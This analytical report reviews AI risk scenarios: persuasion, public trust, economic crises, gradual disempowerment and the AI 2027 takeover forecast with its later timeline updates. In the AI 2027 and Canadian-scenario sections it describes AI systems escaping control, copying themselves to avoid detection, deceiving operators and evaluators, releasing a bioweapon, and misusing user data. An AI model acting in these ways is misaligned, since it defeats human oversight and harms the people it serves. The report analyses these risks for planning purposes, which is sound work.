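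The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. An effect that lasts for months is still notable, but the number of voters reached matters more for an election. Suppose a campaign gets 2% of voters to chat with its AI for about 14 minutes, the median in the first experiment. If those voters shift by 12.9 points on the 100-point scale, the average shift across the electorate is about 0.26 points, falling to about 0.04 points after several months. A campaign could talk to the same people repeatedly, but few voters would volunteer for that without payment.

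That is a good reason to expect AI-made misinformation to have smaller effects than the laboratory results suggest. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that differences in how many people see a message usually matter more than differences in how persuasive it is. Evidence from real elections is thinner. The World Economic Forum names seven countries where fabricated content circulated around recent elections, which shows exposure but not how many votes changed. Overall, the evidence supports planning for fraud and for manipulation by AI systems that people talk to often, but it gives much less support for expecting a general collapse of shared facts by 2027.

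### How the public could turn against AI

People could also lose trust in AI itself, either after an accident or through years of grievance. In the first case, a well-known system fails badly, and people blame the technology as well as the company. They become wary of other AI systems, including ones that have worked well. Customers leave, regulators suspend approvals, and firms that depend on AI lose business. Policy Horizons gives the example of a financial crisis triggered by AI-made content and high-speed automated trading.

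Loss of trust in AI is usually compared to loss of trust in nuclear power. Americans tend to think of Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. American utilities had begun cancelling reactor orders before the accident, so it can't explain the industry's whole decline. Policy Horizons uses the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, after which support for nuclear power fell significantly in Canada and safety worries held back the industry's growth for years. An AI failure in one country could likewise harm trust in AI in another.

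Grievances build more slowly, without any single disaster. Employers and public bodies introduce AI without asking the people it affects, who then find it hard to appeal against mistakes. In 2021 the Dutch government resigned after its tax authority used a self-learning system to look for childcare benefit fraud. The system wrongly identified tens of thousands of families as owing large debts, and the authorities removed more than 3,000 children from their homes. Job losses could add to the anger, and the World Economic Forum warns of anti-technology backlashes among workers who have lost their professional identity.

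So far, distrust hasn't stopped people from using AI. According to Policy Horizons, one index of Canadians' trust in AI fell by 6% between 2018 and 2024, yet a 2024 poll found that 30% of Canadians used AI, up from 25% a year earlier. People may use a chatbot they dislike because it saves them time. Trust is only one of the factors that affect adoption, as GO-Science recognised when it scored the British scenarios.

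The nuclear comparison is also weaker for AI software, because a government can refuse to license a power station but can't easily remove AI from millions of phones. Data centres are more like reactors, since they are large, need permits and have neighbours. A public revolt might therefore block new data centres long before it reduced the use of AI apps.

Loss of control could be the accident that sets off a revolt. If an AI system escaped its operators' control and they stopped it within a day, the direct damage might be small but the loss of trust might last. Planners who treat trust and control as unrelated would miss this risk.

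### The World Economic Forum's ranking

For its latest report, the World Economic Forum surveyed more than 1,300 leaders and experts about 33 global risks. The results on misinformation resemble Canada's, but those on AI depend heavily on the time horizon.

| Risk | For 2026 | Over two years | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and disinformation | 5th | 2nd | 4th |
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 8th | 30th | 5th |

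AI ranks eighth for 2026 but 30th for the two years that follow because the rankings measure different things. For 2026, respondents named the top risk, and 4% chose AI, which was enough for eighth place. The two-year and ten-year rankings use severity scores, so a worried minority has less influence.

The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents either see AI's harms as distant or count them under other risks, such as war and misinformation. If they count them under other risks, AI's low two-year rank understates their concern, because some of that concern is already included in misinformation, which ranks second. AI rises from 30th over two years to fifth over the longer period, the largest rise of any risk in the survey.

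"Adverse outcomes of AI" is as broad a label as "runs wild". The Forum discusses unemployment, loss of purpose, military accidents and loss of control, and calls loss of control "the ultimate threat" to societies. It describes this mainly as gradual disempowerment across the economy, culture and government, though it also warns that companies could stop understanding their own systems if AI does more of the research. Respondents gave one score for the whole category, so planners can't tell from its fifth-place ranking how many respondents were worried about losing control.

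### Four Canadian scenarios without a takeover

Policy Horizons Canada published four *Foresight on AI* scenarios in February 2026. They describe whole future worlds rather than single disruptions, and several of the illustrations are set in 2035. None of the scenarios includes an AI takeover.

In "AI everywhere all at once", AI systems monitor people and make decisions about them almost anywhere they go, and privacy is hard to keep. In "Wired for connection", people rely on AI agents as friends, therapists and even partners. In "Algorithms in the shadows", organisations rush to adopt unreliable systems, and nobody is clearly responsible for the harm. In "Automation's ripples and riptides", AI replaces few jobs entirely, but it undercuts wages and leaves many employees with the tedious task of checking its output.

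Small losses of control do occur. A father asks his AI assistant to order pizza and find a coupon, and it trades his biometric data for the discount. A student complains about a friend, and her phone quietly blocks the friend. Both systems are misaligned, but nothing suggests that they are seeking power. In the largest accident, a botched software update shuts down more than a million robots, and people lose control of them only because they have stopped working.

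"Wired for connection" comes closest to a lasting shift of power. People let their agents decide whom they should see and interpret the world for them, which Policy Horizons warns leaves them open to manipulation. The persuasion experiments make the warning more serious. Hackenburg and colleagues tested conversations between strangers and suggested that AI's real influence may depend on how often people talk to it. An AI companion could talk to its owner every day for years, giving the company behind it repeated exposure that political campaigns rarely get.

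Trust is the main theme of "Algorithms in the shadows". Policy Horizons says that one prominent failure could damage trust in AI as Chernobyl damaged trust in nuclear energy, and that people may also stop trusting the institutions that used the failed system. In its ten insights of 2025, it had mentioned extinction only as a story that might make the public mistrust AI. Policy Horizons gave no odds for an AI takeover in either publication, so leaving it out does not mean they judged it unlikely. But a department that tested its plans only against these four worlds would never have to work out who could shut down a system that resisted.

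## Job loss and market collapse: the economic scenarios

In the Canadian scenarios, AI undercuts wages but replaces few jobs entirely. Other scenarios from early 2026 go much further and include mass unemployment, a stock market crash and bad home loans. Some assume that AI works so well that companies no longer need their staff, while others assume that it earns too little to repay its investors. Both could end in a recession, but they call for different remedies and carry different risks of losing control of AI.

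### The World Economic Forum's four futures for jobs

The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) describes four scenarios for 2030, which the Forum wrote with corporate strategy chiefs and other experts. The scenarios differ in whether AI's capability and autonomy grow exponentially or incrementally, and in whether most workers have the skills for an economy that runs on AI.

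| | Most workers are ready | Few workers are ready |
|---|---|---|
| **Exponential AI progress** | **Supercharged Progress.** Global growth nears double digits. Many occupations vanish, and people move into supervising large numbers of AI agents. | **The Age of Displacement.** Companies automate because they can't find skilled staff. Technology does more than half of all tasks, unemployment spikes and tax revenue shrinks. |
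| **Incremental AI progress** | **Co-Pilot Economy.** People and AI work in teams. Productivity rises steadily, and wage gaps narrow slightly among mid- and high-skilled workers. | **Stalled Progress.** A few companies gain. Many displaced workers move into less productive and less secure jobs. |

Training seems to protect employment better than pay, although the grid makes it look decisive. In Supercharged Progress, most workers are ready and the pay premium for AI skills nearly doubles, but wages plummet across most sectors. Of more than 10,000 executives in the Forum's 2024 survey, only 12% expected AI to raise wages, while 54% expected it to displace existing jobs and 24% expected it to create new ones.

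The World Economic Forum gives no probabilities for its scenarios, and for unemployment, productivity and inequality it shows only the direction of change. It also leaves out any future in which people lose control of AI. It lists "weakening control over AI agents" as a risk of Supercharged Progress, and in The Age of Displacement some businesses hand all their decisions to AI agents with little or no human oversight. But the Forum treats this mostly as a staffing problem and does not explore what would happen if those agents were misaligned.

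The set also omits a market crash caused by successful AI. The Forum assumes a correction in AI companies' share prices only in the two futures where progress is slow. Six weeks later, an investment research firm described a crash in a future where progress is very fast.

### Citrini's chain from layoffs to bad loans

Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, published on 22 February 2026, is written as a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028. In the scenario, American unemployment is 10.2% by then and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from a peak in October 2026. Citrini calls the story "a scenario, not a prediction" and does not estimate its probability.

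In Citrini's scenario, the trouble starts in software, when coding agents become good enough for a company to build its own version of a program it used to rent. Software vendors have to cut their prices, so they lay off staff and spend the savings on AI. Their customers do the same, and because vendors often charge per employee, the vendor loses a licence with every layoff at a customer. Citrini imagines a company that once spent $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its AI budget has quadrupled while its total costs have fallen by $15 million.

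In Citrini's scenario, displaced workers take worse jobs. In one example, a product manager on $180,000 becomes an Uber driver on $45,000, and thousands of people like her push down pay for existing drivers. High earners live on savings for two or three quarters, so the fall in spending appears late in the statistics. Companies with weakening sales then buy more AI to protect their margins, which causes more layoffs, in what Citrini calls "a feedback loop with no natural brake".

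The damage then spreads to investment funds, which have lent heavily to software companies on the assumption that subscription income would continue. When it stops, the borrowers default. The funds should be able to wait out the losses, because their investors can't withdraw money at short notice. But the big asset managers also own life insurers, and have put policyholders' savings into the same loans. In Citrini Research's account, regulators then make the insurers hold more capital against these loans, so the insurers must raise money or sell assets in a market that is already seizing up.

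In the memo's scenario, the disruption reaches mortgages last, and the memo ends before they collapse. Americans owe about $13 trillion on their homes, and many of the safest borrowers are white-collar workers whose pay has collapsed. By June 2028 missed payments are rising in San Francisco and Seattle but remain well below 2008 levels. Citrini expects a full mortgage crisis would take the total fall in share prices to about 57%. The government also has less to spend on a rescue, because it raises most of its money by taxing work and labour's share of national income has dropped from 56% to 46% in four years.

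One of the memo's central numbers is hard to reproduce. Citrini says white-collar workers account for half of employment and about 75% of discretionary spending, and claims that losing 2% of white-collar jobs would cut discretionary spending by 3–4%. If the workers who lost those jobs were average white-collar earners and stopped all discretionary spending, the cut would be 1.5% (2% of 75%). The cut could be larger if the layoffs fell on the very highest paid, or if frightened colleagues also spent less, as Citrini suggests they would. The spiral therefore depends a good deal on fear among people who still have jobs.

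### The market's reaction and the economists' objections

The S&P 500 fell about 1% on the Monday after publication. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. But 2 News' *Financial Markets Wall Street* (2026), an Associated Press report, listed President Trump's new tariffs first among the causes. IBM fell 13%, its worst day in 25 years, but Oninvest's *A new wave of soft-apocalypse and fears over duties* (2026) linked that fall to new features that the AI company Anthropic had announced for its coding product.

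The memo probably had its clearest effect on delivery and payments companies, whose shares also fell that day, according to Vlastelica and Ford's *Taleb, Citrini fuel AI scare trade*. Citrini had singled out DoorDash, Mastercard and American Express, and a new coding product would not obviously hurt any of them. Even so, few investors can have thought the whole scenario likely. On a crude calculation, if investors had raised their estimate of the chance of a 38% crash by less than three percentage points, that would be enough to explain a 1% fall, even assuming the memo caused all of it.

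Frank Flight of Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a reply on 24 February. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, summarises his objections. Flight argued that companies adopt new technology slowly even when it improves quickly. He also pointed out that replacing office workers on this scale would take far more computing power, which would push up its price. Employers would have no reason to switch to machines for tasks where they cost more than people.

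Flight's main objection concerned demand. If AI lets companies produce more at lower cost, prices fall and customers can buy more. The wages workers lose become profit for somebody else, who will spend it, invest it or pay tax on it. He argued that Citrini's result would require labour income to collapse completely and the owners of capital to spend nothing.

This condition is stronger than necessary. Suppose $30 million moves from employees who spend 90% of their income to shareholders who spend 40% of theirs. Consumer spending falls by $15 million, even though the shareholders spend $12 million of what they receive. Total demand then depends on whether investment fills the gap. In the memo's scenario it might well, because big technology companies are still putting $150–200 billion a quarter into data centres, and that money pays builders, electricians and chipmakers. Citrini never fully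 explains why such a large investment boom doesn't slow the decline. Flight's objection is therefore strong against an endless self-reinforcing spiral, but weaker against a recession.

*The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom* (Bloch, 2026) copies the memo's format and date and opens with unemployment at 3.1%. Like the memo, it starts from abundant machine intelligence, so a reader can't choose between the two by judging which is more coherent.

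Labour data from early 2026 favoured Flight, at least on timing. Job advertisements for software engineers on Indeed were up 11% on a year earlier, in the months when Citrini had placed the first wave of layoffs. Flight also cited an analysis by the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis, which found that daily use of generative AI at work was unexpectedly stable. But job advertisements measure vacancies rather than employment, and a rise in the total could hide a fall in openings for beginners.

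The claim that workers might miss out on the gains has better support. Lichtenberg describes the "Engels' pause", the economist Robert Allen's name for a period around 1800 when output per person in Britain rose and wages stagnated. The Bank of America Institute reported in February 2026 that recent productivity gains had gone mostly to profits, while labour's share of American output fell. AI can't have started this, because Allen dates the present pause to the early 1970s, and Citrini's own figures show labour's share falling from 64% in 1974 to 56% in 2024. The evidence points to an old trend that AI could make worse, with little sign of a sudden break.

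Citrini argues that bad news will appear late because high earners have savings. This makes the scenario harder to refute with current statistics, but Citrini also gives some figures that can be checked. In its scenario, American job openings fall below 5.5 million in a report for October 2026, and new unemployment claims reach 487,000 a week in the third quarter of 2027. Planners could use both figures as early warnings, much as Scoblic and Tetlock proposed doing with clusters of questions.

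### When automation raises wages and when it destroys them

Korinek and Suh (2024) model wages formally in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They divide all human work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the computing power a machine needs to do each one. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity and only people can do the rest. Technology steadily raises that level.

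Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the stock of capital (machines, buildings and computers) and L the supply of labour. Companies spread their capital over the automated tasks, so each gets K/Φ. They spread their workers over the remaining tasks, so each gets L/(1 − Φ). Labour is scarce, and people earn more than machines, as long as each automated task has more capital than each human task has labour. Rearranging gives the condition

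K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ).

When automation passes this point, so few human-only tasks remain that some people have to work alongside machines on automated tasks. An extra worker is then worth no more than an extra machine, so the two earn the same.

Wages before that point depend on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Korinek and Suh assume that it can't do so very well, just as faster booking software is little use to a restaurant with nobody to cook. With the value they use in their simulations (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), output Y and the wage w are

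Y = A / [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L] and w = Y²(1 − Φ)² / (A × L²),

where A is the general level of productivity. Automation raises Y, which pulls wages up, but it shrinks (1 − Φ), which pulls them down. The table gives the results for an economy with K = 4, L = 1 and A = 1.

| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 25% | 1.73 | 1.68 | 97% |
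| 50% | 3.20 | 2.56 | 80% |
| 60% | 4.00 | 2.56 | 64% |
| 70% | 4.71 | 1.99 | 42% |
| 80% or more | 5.00 | 1.00 | 20% |

Wages rise until machines do a little over half the tasks, then fall back to where they started by the time machines do 80%, while output keeps rising. The drop is much more abrupt in one of Korinek and Suh's own examples, which has ten units of capital per unit of labour and tasks that substitute for each other even less well. In that example, wages climb until machines do about 83% of the work and then fall by about 85%. Rising pay in the early years of AI is therefore weak evidence that pay will keep rising.

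This also makes Flight's argument about computing costs less reassuring. Companies in the model stop replacing people once machines cost as much as workers, but by then machines have become more expensive and wages have fallen to the same level.

The table holds capital fixed. In reality companies build more machines, which makes labour scarce again and raises wages. Korinek and Suh describe the outcome as a race between automation and capital accumulation. Suppose human-only tasks never run out entirely, but their share shrinks by a constant percentage each year. The fastest that capital can grow in the long run is (A − ρ − δ)/η, where ρ is people's impatience, δ is the rate at which capital wears out and η is how strongly they prefer steady consumption. With the paper's values this is (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1)/2, or 18% a year. There are then three possible outcomes:

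- If human-only tasks shrink by up to 9% a year, wages grow at twice that rate. Shrinkage of 1% a year gives wage growth of 2%, close to what rich countries have had over the past century.
- Between 9% and 18%, wages still grow, but faster automation now slows them down. At 15% a year, wages grow by 6% and output by 18%, so workers' share of income dwindles. (The paper's proposition has that share rising to one in this range, but its own growth rates imply that it falls to zero.)
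- Above 18%, automation outruns capital. Wages collapse to the level of A and stay there.

If the amount of work that only people can do shrinks by 18% a year, it halves about every four years. The exact thresholds shouldn't be taken seriously, because no rich country's capital stock has grown nearly that fast for long. The speed of automation matters separately from its extent, and this result is more robust.

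The extent of automation matters most if human abilities have an upper limit. In that case machines can eventually do every task that people can, and wages collapse however much people save and invest. With the starting values in Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages fall by about 64%. If full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly at first and then collapse before it is complete. If it takes five years, they collapse after about three. In another simulation, AI quickly automates a large share of work but leaves many difficult tasks that take much longer to automate. Wages crash, then begin to recover around the ninth year as capital catches up. A government would then need to support people through about a decade of low wages, whereas full automation would require a permanent source of income other than wages.

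Two extensions of the model have opposite effects on wages. If production also needs a fixed input, such as land or minerals, capital can't keep growing, and wages eventually fall to the return on capital even with an endless supply of tasks that only humans can do. If AI also automates research, productivity rises faster, and everyone's earnings, including workers', can rise with it.

The model has no unemployment because wages fall until everyone has work. It also has no shortage of customers, and a single representative household owns all the capital, so a wage collapse doesn't leave anyone poor. The model can therefore show when labour loses its value, but it can't test Citrini's spiral of layoffs and weak spending. It also can't explain why British officials expected mass job loss to cancel most of the growth in their Transformation Economy scenario but not in Take-Off.

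### When AI disappoints investors instead

A crash could also come from AI falling short. Companies have borrowed and spent heavily expecting AI to earn a great deal of money, and if it doesn't, lenders and shareholders lose. In the "AI and capex collapse" scenario in Aberdeen Investments' *Global Macro Research*, spending on AI dries up, technology shares fall sharply and defaults surge among companies that borrowed from private lenders. A recession follows, similar to the one after the dotcom bust, and American output shrinks by 1.5% over three quarters while unemployment rises by two percentage points. Aberdeen gives this a 15% probability. It also added a separate job-loss scenario, "AI eats all the jobs", which was inspired by Citrini, though Aberdeen tried to make the economics more coherent.

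The two kinds of crisis could look alike for the first few months, since both involve falling share prices, bad loans to software companies and rising unemployment. Spending on AI is the best way to tell them apart.

| | AI replaces workers (Citrini) | AI disappoints investors (Aberdeen) |
|---|---|---|
| **Spending on AI** | Keeps growing | Collapses |
| **Unemployment** | Reaches 10.2% | Rises by two percentage points |
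| **Private loans** | Software companies default because AI replaces their products | Defaults surge as the technology sector contracts |
| **Interest-rate cuts** | Ease the strain on lenders but don't bring back the jobs | The central bank cuts sharply in response to weak growth |

A central bank that mistook workers being replaced by AI for an ordinary recession might cut interest rates and wait for employers to rehire. In Citrini's scenario, employers wouldn't rehire, because an AI agent at $200 a month would still be cheaper than the product manager it replaced.

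If AI disappoints, workers could be better off after a few years. In the World Economic Forum's Co-Pilot Economy scenario, the "AI bubble" bursts in the mid-2020s, investors stop funding the most advanced systems, and companies invest in training people to use the tools they already have. The scenario is probably too optimistic about the recession that would come first. But a bust would also slow the development of systems that might escape control, so planners who worry about both AI takeover and a market crash should not simply add the two risks together.

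Aberdeen no longer treats its scenarios as mutually exclusive, and both crises could occur within its three-year horizon. Investors could lose faith in AI in one year, and workers could start losing jobs to better AI two years later.

### How job loss could become loss of control

Workers have influence partly because other people need them. A city that gets most of its revenue from taxes on nurses, bus drivers and clerks has a practical reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. If AI replaced these workers, they could still vote but would lose the power to strike. If a few AI companies then paid most of the taxes, the city would have more reason to listen to those companies.

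Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this process could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning the permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. It would not require a hostile AI or any single breakthrough. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar gradual loss of control, in which capable AI spreads widely, people lose their paid work, and eventually they can't afford the basics. In this scenario, nobody intends the result and no single AI system causes it.

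Job loss alone doesn't amount to loss of control. In Citrini's story, power moves from employees to the people who own the computing power. Wealth would be severely concentrated, but people would still be in charge. Loss of control would require the owners and managers to hand over their own decisions as well. Competition could push them to do so. If a company that lets AI set its prices and choose its suppliers consistently beats one whose directors insist on reviewing everything, those directors will be under pressure to stop reviewing. The Forum's Age of Displacement includes companies that have handed over decisions in this way, though it attributes this to a shortage of skilled staff.

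*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes the main objection to this argument, which is that gradual scenarios all assume technological progress will continue without interruption. In a process that takes decades, many things can go wrong for AI as well as for people. Investors might pull out, as in Aberdeen's bust, or mass unemployment might leave companies with too few customers to pay for the next generation of systems. Angry voters might also stop the process.

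The objection is strong against any particular timetable but weaker against the general direction, because the internet kept spreading after the dotcom bust and AI could do the same after a crash. An interruption would mainly help if governments used the time to decide which powers people should keep.

Planners therefore need to treat income and influence separately. Citrini imagines a "Shared AI Prosperity Act" that would pay households a dividend from AI's earnings. The dividend would keep people fed and might end the fall in consumer spending, but it would do much less for their influence, since they would depend on whoever controlled the payments. Korinek and Suh consider a society that reserves some jobs for people even after machines can do them, and find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" would keep wages growing. Their examples are priests, judges and, elsewhere, lawmakers. Keeping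 judges and lawmakers human would do little for the average wage, because there are so few of them, but it would leave people with the authority to overrule a machine.

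## AI 2027: a takeover told as a dated forecast

*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, describes a much faster loss of control than the gradual scenarios, in which people lose their influence over many years and no single AI system causes the loss. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, automates its own AI research during 2027, and in one of two endings its systems kill everyone by the middle of 2030. The team said it aimed for predictive accuracy, which the British and Canadian planners never claimed to do, and it included enough dates and numbers for readers to check the forecast.

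### How the team built the story

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit, to write the promised sequel to *What 2026 Looks Like*. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) reports that the group spent nearly a year refining hundreds of predictions before the blogger Scott Alexander helped turn them into a narrative. SHRM, an American association for human resources staff, lists five supporting forecasts, which cover computing power, when AI could automate coding, how fast progress would then be, the goals AI systems might acquire, and security against theft.

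The team wrote the story one period at a time until it reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. It also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies, and took comments from more than 100 people. The team wrote the takeover ending first, then a more hopeful branch starting from roughly the same premises.

The forecast up to the end of 2026 mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, AI speeds up AI research, and progress exceeds those trends by an amount the team had to guess. The team warned that its uncertainty grows substantially after 2026, and the entire takeover happens in that later period.

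### From coding agents to a fork in the road

The story measures AI's contribution to research with a "progress multiplier". In early 2026 OpenBrain's model Agent-1 gives a multiplier of 1.5, meaning the company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. Better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress, and the rest comes from more computing power, so overall progress speeds up by roughly 25%. Later versions of Agent-1 raise the multiplier to 2. In January 2027 Agent-2 raises it to 3, and each human researcher now manages a team of AI agents.

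OpenBrain's safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it could probably hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. The team's tests do not show whether it would try. AI overtakes the best human programmers in March. A later model, Agent-4, then takes over the research, and by the end of the year AI outperforms people at every task.

The misalignment starts in training. OpenBrain trains its models to follow a "Spec", a document it writes to set out how they should behave, but its researchers cannot check whether a model has absorbed it. A model that values honesty and a model that is honest only because evaluators catch its lies would pass the same tests, and the difference would appear only once people could no longer check the answers. Agent-4 turns out to have goals of its own, and the company is relying on it to align the next model.

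*AI 2027* splits at this point, and Industriemagazin's *AI 2027* (2026) summarises both branches. In the "race" ending, fear of China outweighs safety concerns. Governments, armies and industry adopt superintelligent systems, which deceive their operators and eventually release a biological weapon. In the hopeful "slowdown" ending, the American government centralises computing power, brings in outside overseers and in effect forces the leading company to slow down. Alignment improves, there is no AI takeover and most people benefit, but power is extremely concentrated in the small group of officials and executives who control the superintelligence.

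### Ten plausible steps

The team presented the scenario as one of many possible futures. In November 2025 it added a note to *AI 2027* saying that 2027 had been its most likely single year for AGI, and that its median dates were somewhat later. Many readers missed the difference. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 15% chance and every other year less, 2027 is the most likely year, but there is still an 85% chance that AGI arrives in some other year or never. The team also thought that the climb to superintelligence, which takes about a year in the story, could plausibly go five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

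Eli Lifland, a member of the AI 2027 team, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working through a specific case is useful even if that case is improbable. He gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that AI systems would have the particular goals they have in the story.

A detailed story can seem more likely than it is because readers tend to judge it by how well each event explains the next. Adding detail to a prediction can't make it more likely, but "Chinese spies steal a model, its American developer rushes out the next one, nobody finishes the safety tests, and AI takes over by 2030" sounds more believable than "AI takes over by 2030" because everyone has a motive.

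The probability of the whole story falls quickly as steps are added. Five steps at 80% each gave about 33%, but ten give 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The result is also very sensitive to the estimate for each step, since ten steps at 90% give about 35% and ten at 70% give under 3%. Nobody can tell a 70% step from a 90% step in a world with superintelligence, so this method is better for lowering confidence in a forecast than for estimating its probability.

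Multiplying the probabilities of every event in *AI 2027* gives the probability of that exact story, but this can understate the probability of its ending, because some of the events hardly affect it. For example, Lifland considered the AI systems' goals in the story 10–20% likely. If the systems acquired quite different goals that also conflicted with human survival, the story would be wrong but the outcome would be just as bad.

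Other routes to a takeover might not involve China, a stolen model or a company like OpenBrain. Suppose there are five independent routes, each with the same 11% chance (10.7% before rounding). The chance that at least one leads to a takeover is then 1 − (1 − 0.107)⁵, or about 43%. A planner who dismissed takeover because one story was improbable would have greatly underestimated the risk.

Real routes aren't independent, however, because they share causes. A reliable method of alignment would block most of them at once, and so might an international pause. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone finds such a method, in which case no route leads to takeover. To keep the average at 10.7%, each route must have a 21.4% chance in the other half of cases. The chance that at least one route succeeds is then about 35%. If the routes all succeeded or failed together, it would be about 11%.

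Dependence can also raise the combined probability. Two fully dated stories can't both come true, so their probabilities add up, and five of them at 10.7% each would give 54%. The possible range is wide, and a planner has to judge how many distinct routes exist and what they have in common. The team's own estimates for the outcome cover every route. Its members can therefore expect *AI 2027* as written to be wrong and still put the chance of extinction from misaligned AI at 10–30%, according to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026).

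### Trouble with the timeline model

The original forecast for automated coding relied heavily on METR's measurements of task length, known as time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged that this method has "huge weaknesses". It is unclear how long the horizon would have to be before a company could do without human programmers, and perhaps no finite length would be enough. Forecasters also disagree strongly about whether to expect the horizon's growth to speed up.

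The second disagreement, over the shape of the curve, can affect the forecast more than everything else in the model. If a one-hour horizon doubles every four months, ten doublings take 40 months and bring it to 1,024 hours, or about six working months. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, all future doublings together take 4/(1 − 0.9) months, which is also 40, so the horizon becomes infinite by then. That date would be the same if the horizon had started at one minute, so measuring the starting horizon more accurately would not change it.

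The team has corrected several mistakes, including a wrongly drawn trajectory in a published graph and an overestimate of how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025. It made that estimate before METR published a randomised trial in which open-source developers took longer on tasks when they could use AI. In December 2025 the team replaced its model. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the team now expected less help from AI before that point.

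Its forecast dates then began to move later, as the table shows. An "automated coder" is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A "superhuman AI researcher" is a more demanding milestone. A company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

| Date of forecast | What the team expected |
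|---|---|
| April 2025 | In the story, superhuman coding in March 2027 and superintelligence around the end of that year. The team's medians were somewhat later. |
| December 2025 | Automated coding around 2029 (Kokotajlo) or the early 2030s (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier dates. Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. |
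| November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027 |

This movement came partly from data and partly from judgement. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cited faster growth in METR's measurements. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because a new Anthropic model had impressed him. At his estimated doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

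### How 2025 compared with the story

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project scored each of its own numerical predictions by pace. A score of 1 means that events moved as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast. Averaging the scores by category put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A plain average of the individual predictions gives 75%, but the team trusted that figure less because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power.

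| Measure | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading American company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The result for coding horizons depends on which version of the forecast is used as the baseline. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the team's April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the faulty graph. Forecasters who grade themselves have some freedom in choices like this, so the separate measures are worth checking as well as the average.

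AI 2027 places the progress from automated coding to superintelligence between 21 and 33 months after its publication. At 65% of that pace, this period would run from about 32 to 51 months after publication, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The team also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### The acceleration of 2026

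The next surprise was in the other direction. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal research and published its findings on 5 November 2026. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that test scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Part of the evidence came from three unreleased models. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Its best overall guess was that progress had doubled in speed, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

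People were still directing the research, mostly using AI as an assistant. In informal polls and interviews, staff with access to the best internal model said that, on average, it made them about 12 times as productive. If they were right, most of that gain was not leading to faster progress, perhaps because experiments still took time and computing power. They may have been exaggerating.

Outsiders can't settle the question. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Readers have to trust METR's judgement, especially on the 80% figure. Rodriguez also points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (2026) that the doubling applies to the kinds of task that are easy to measure.

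Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that METR's estimates imply a 1.7-fold acceleration from AI, five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* story. The team's most aggressive forecast, from August, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All the contributors now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

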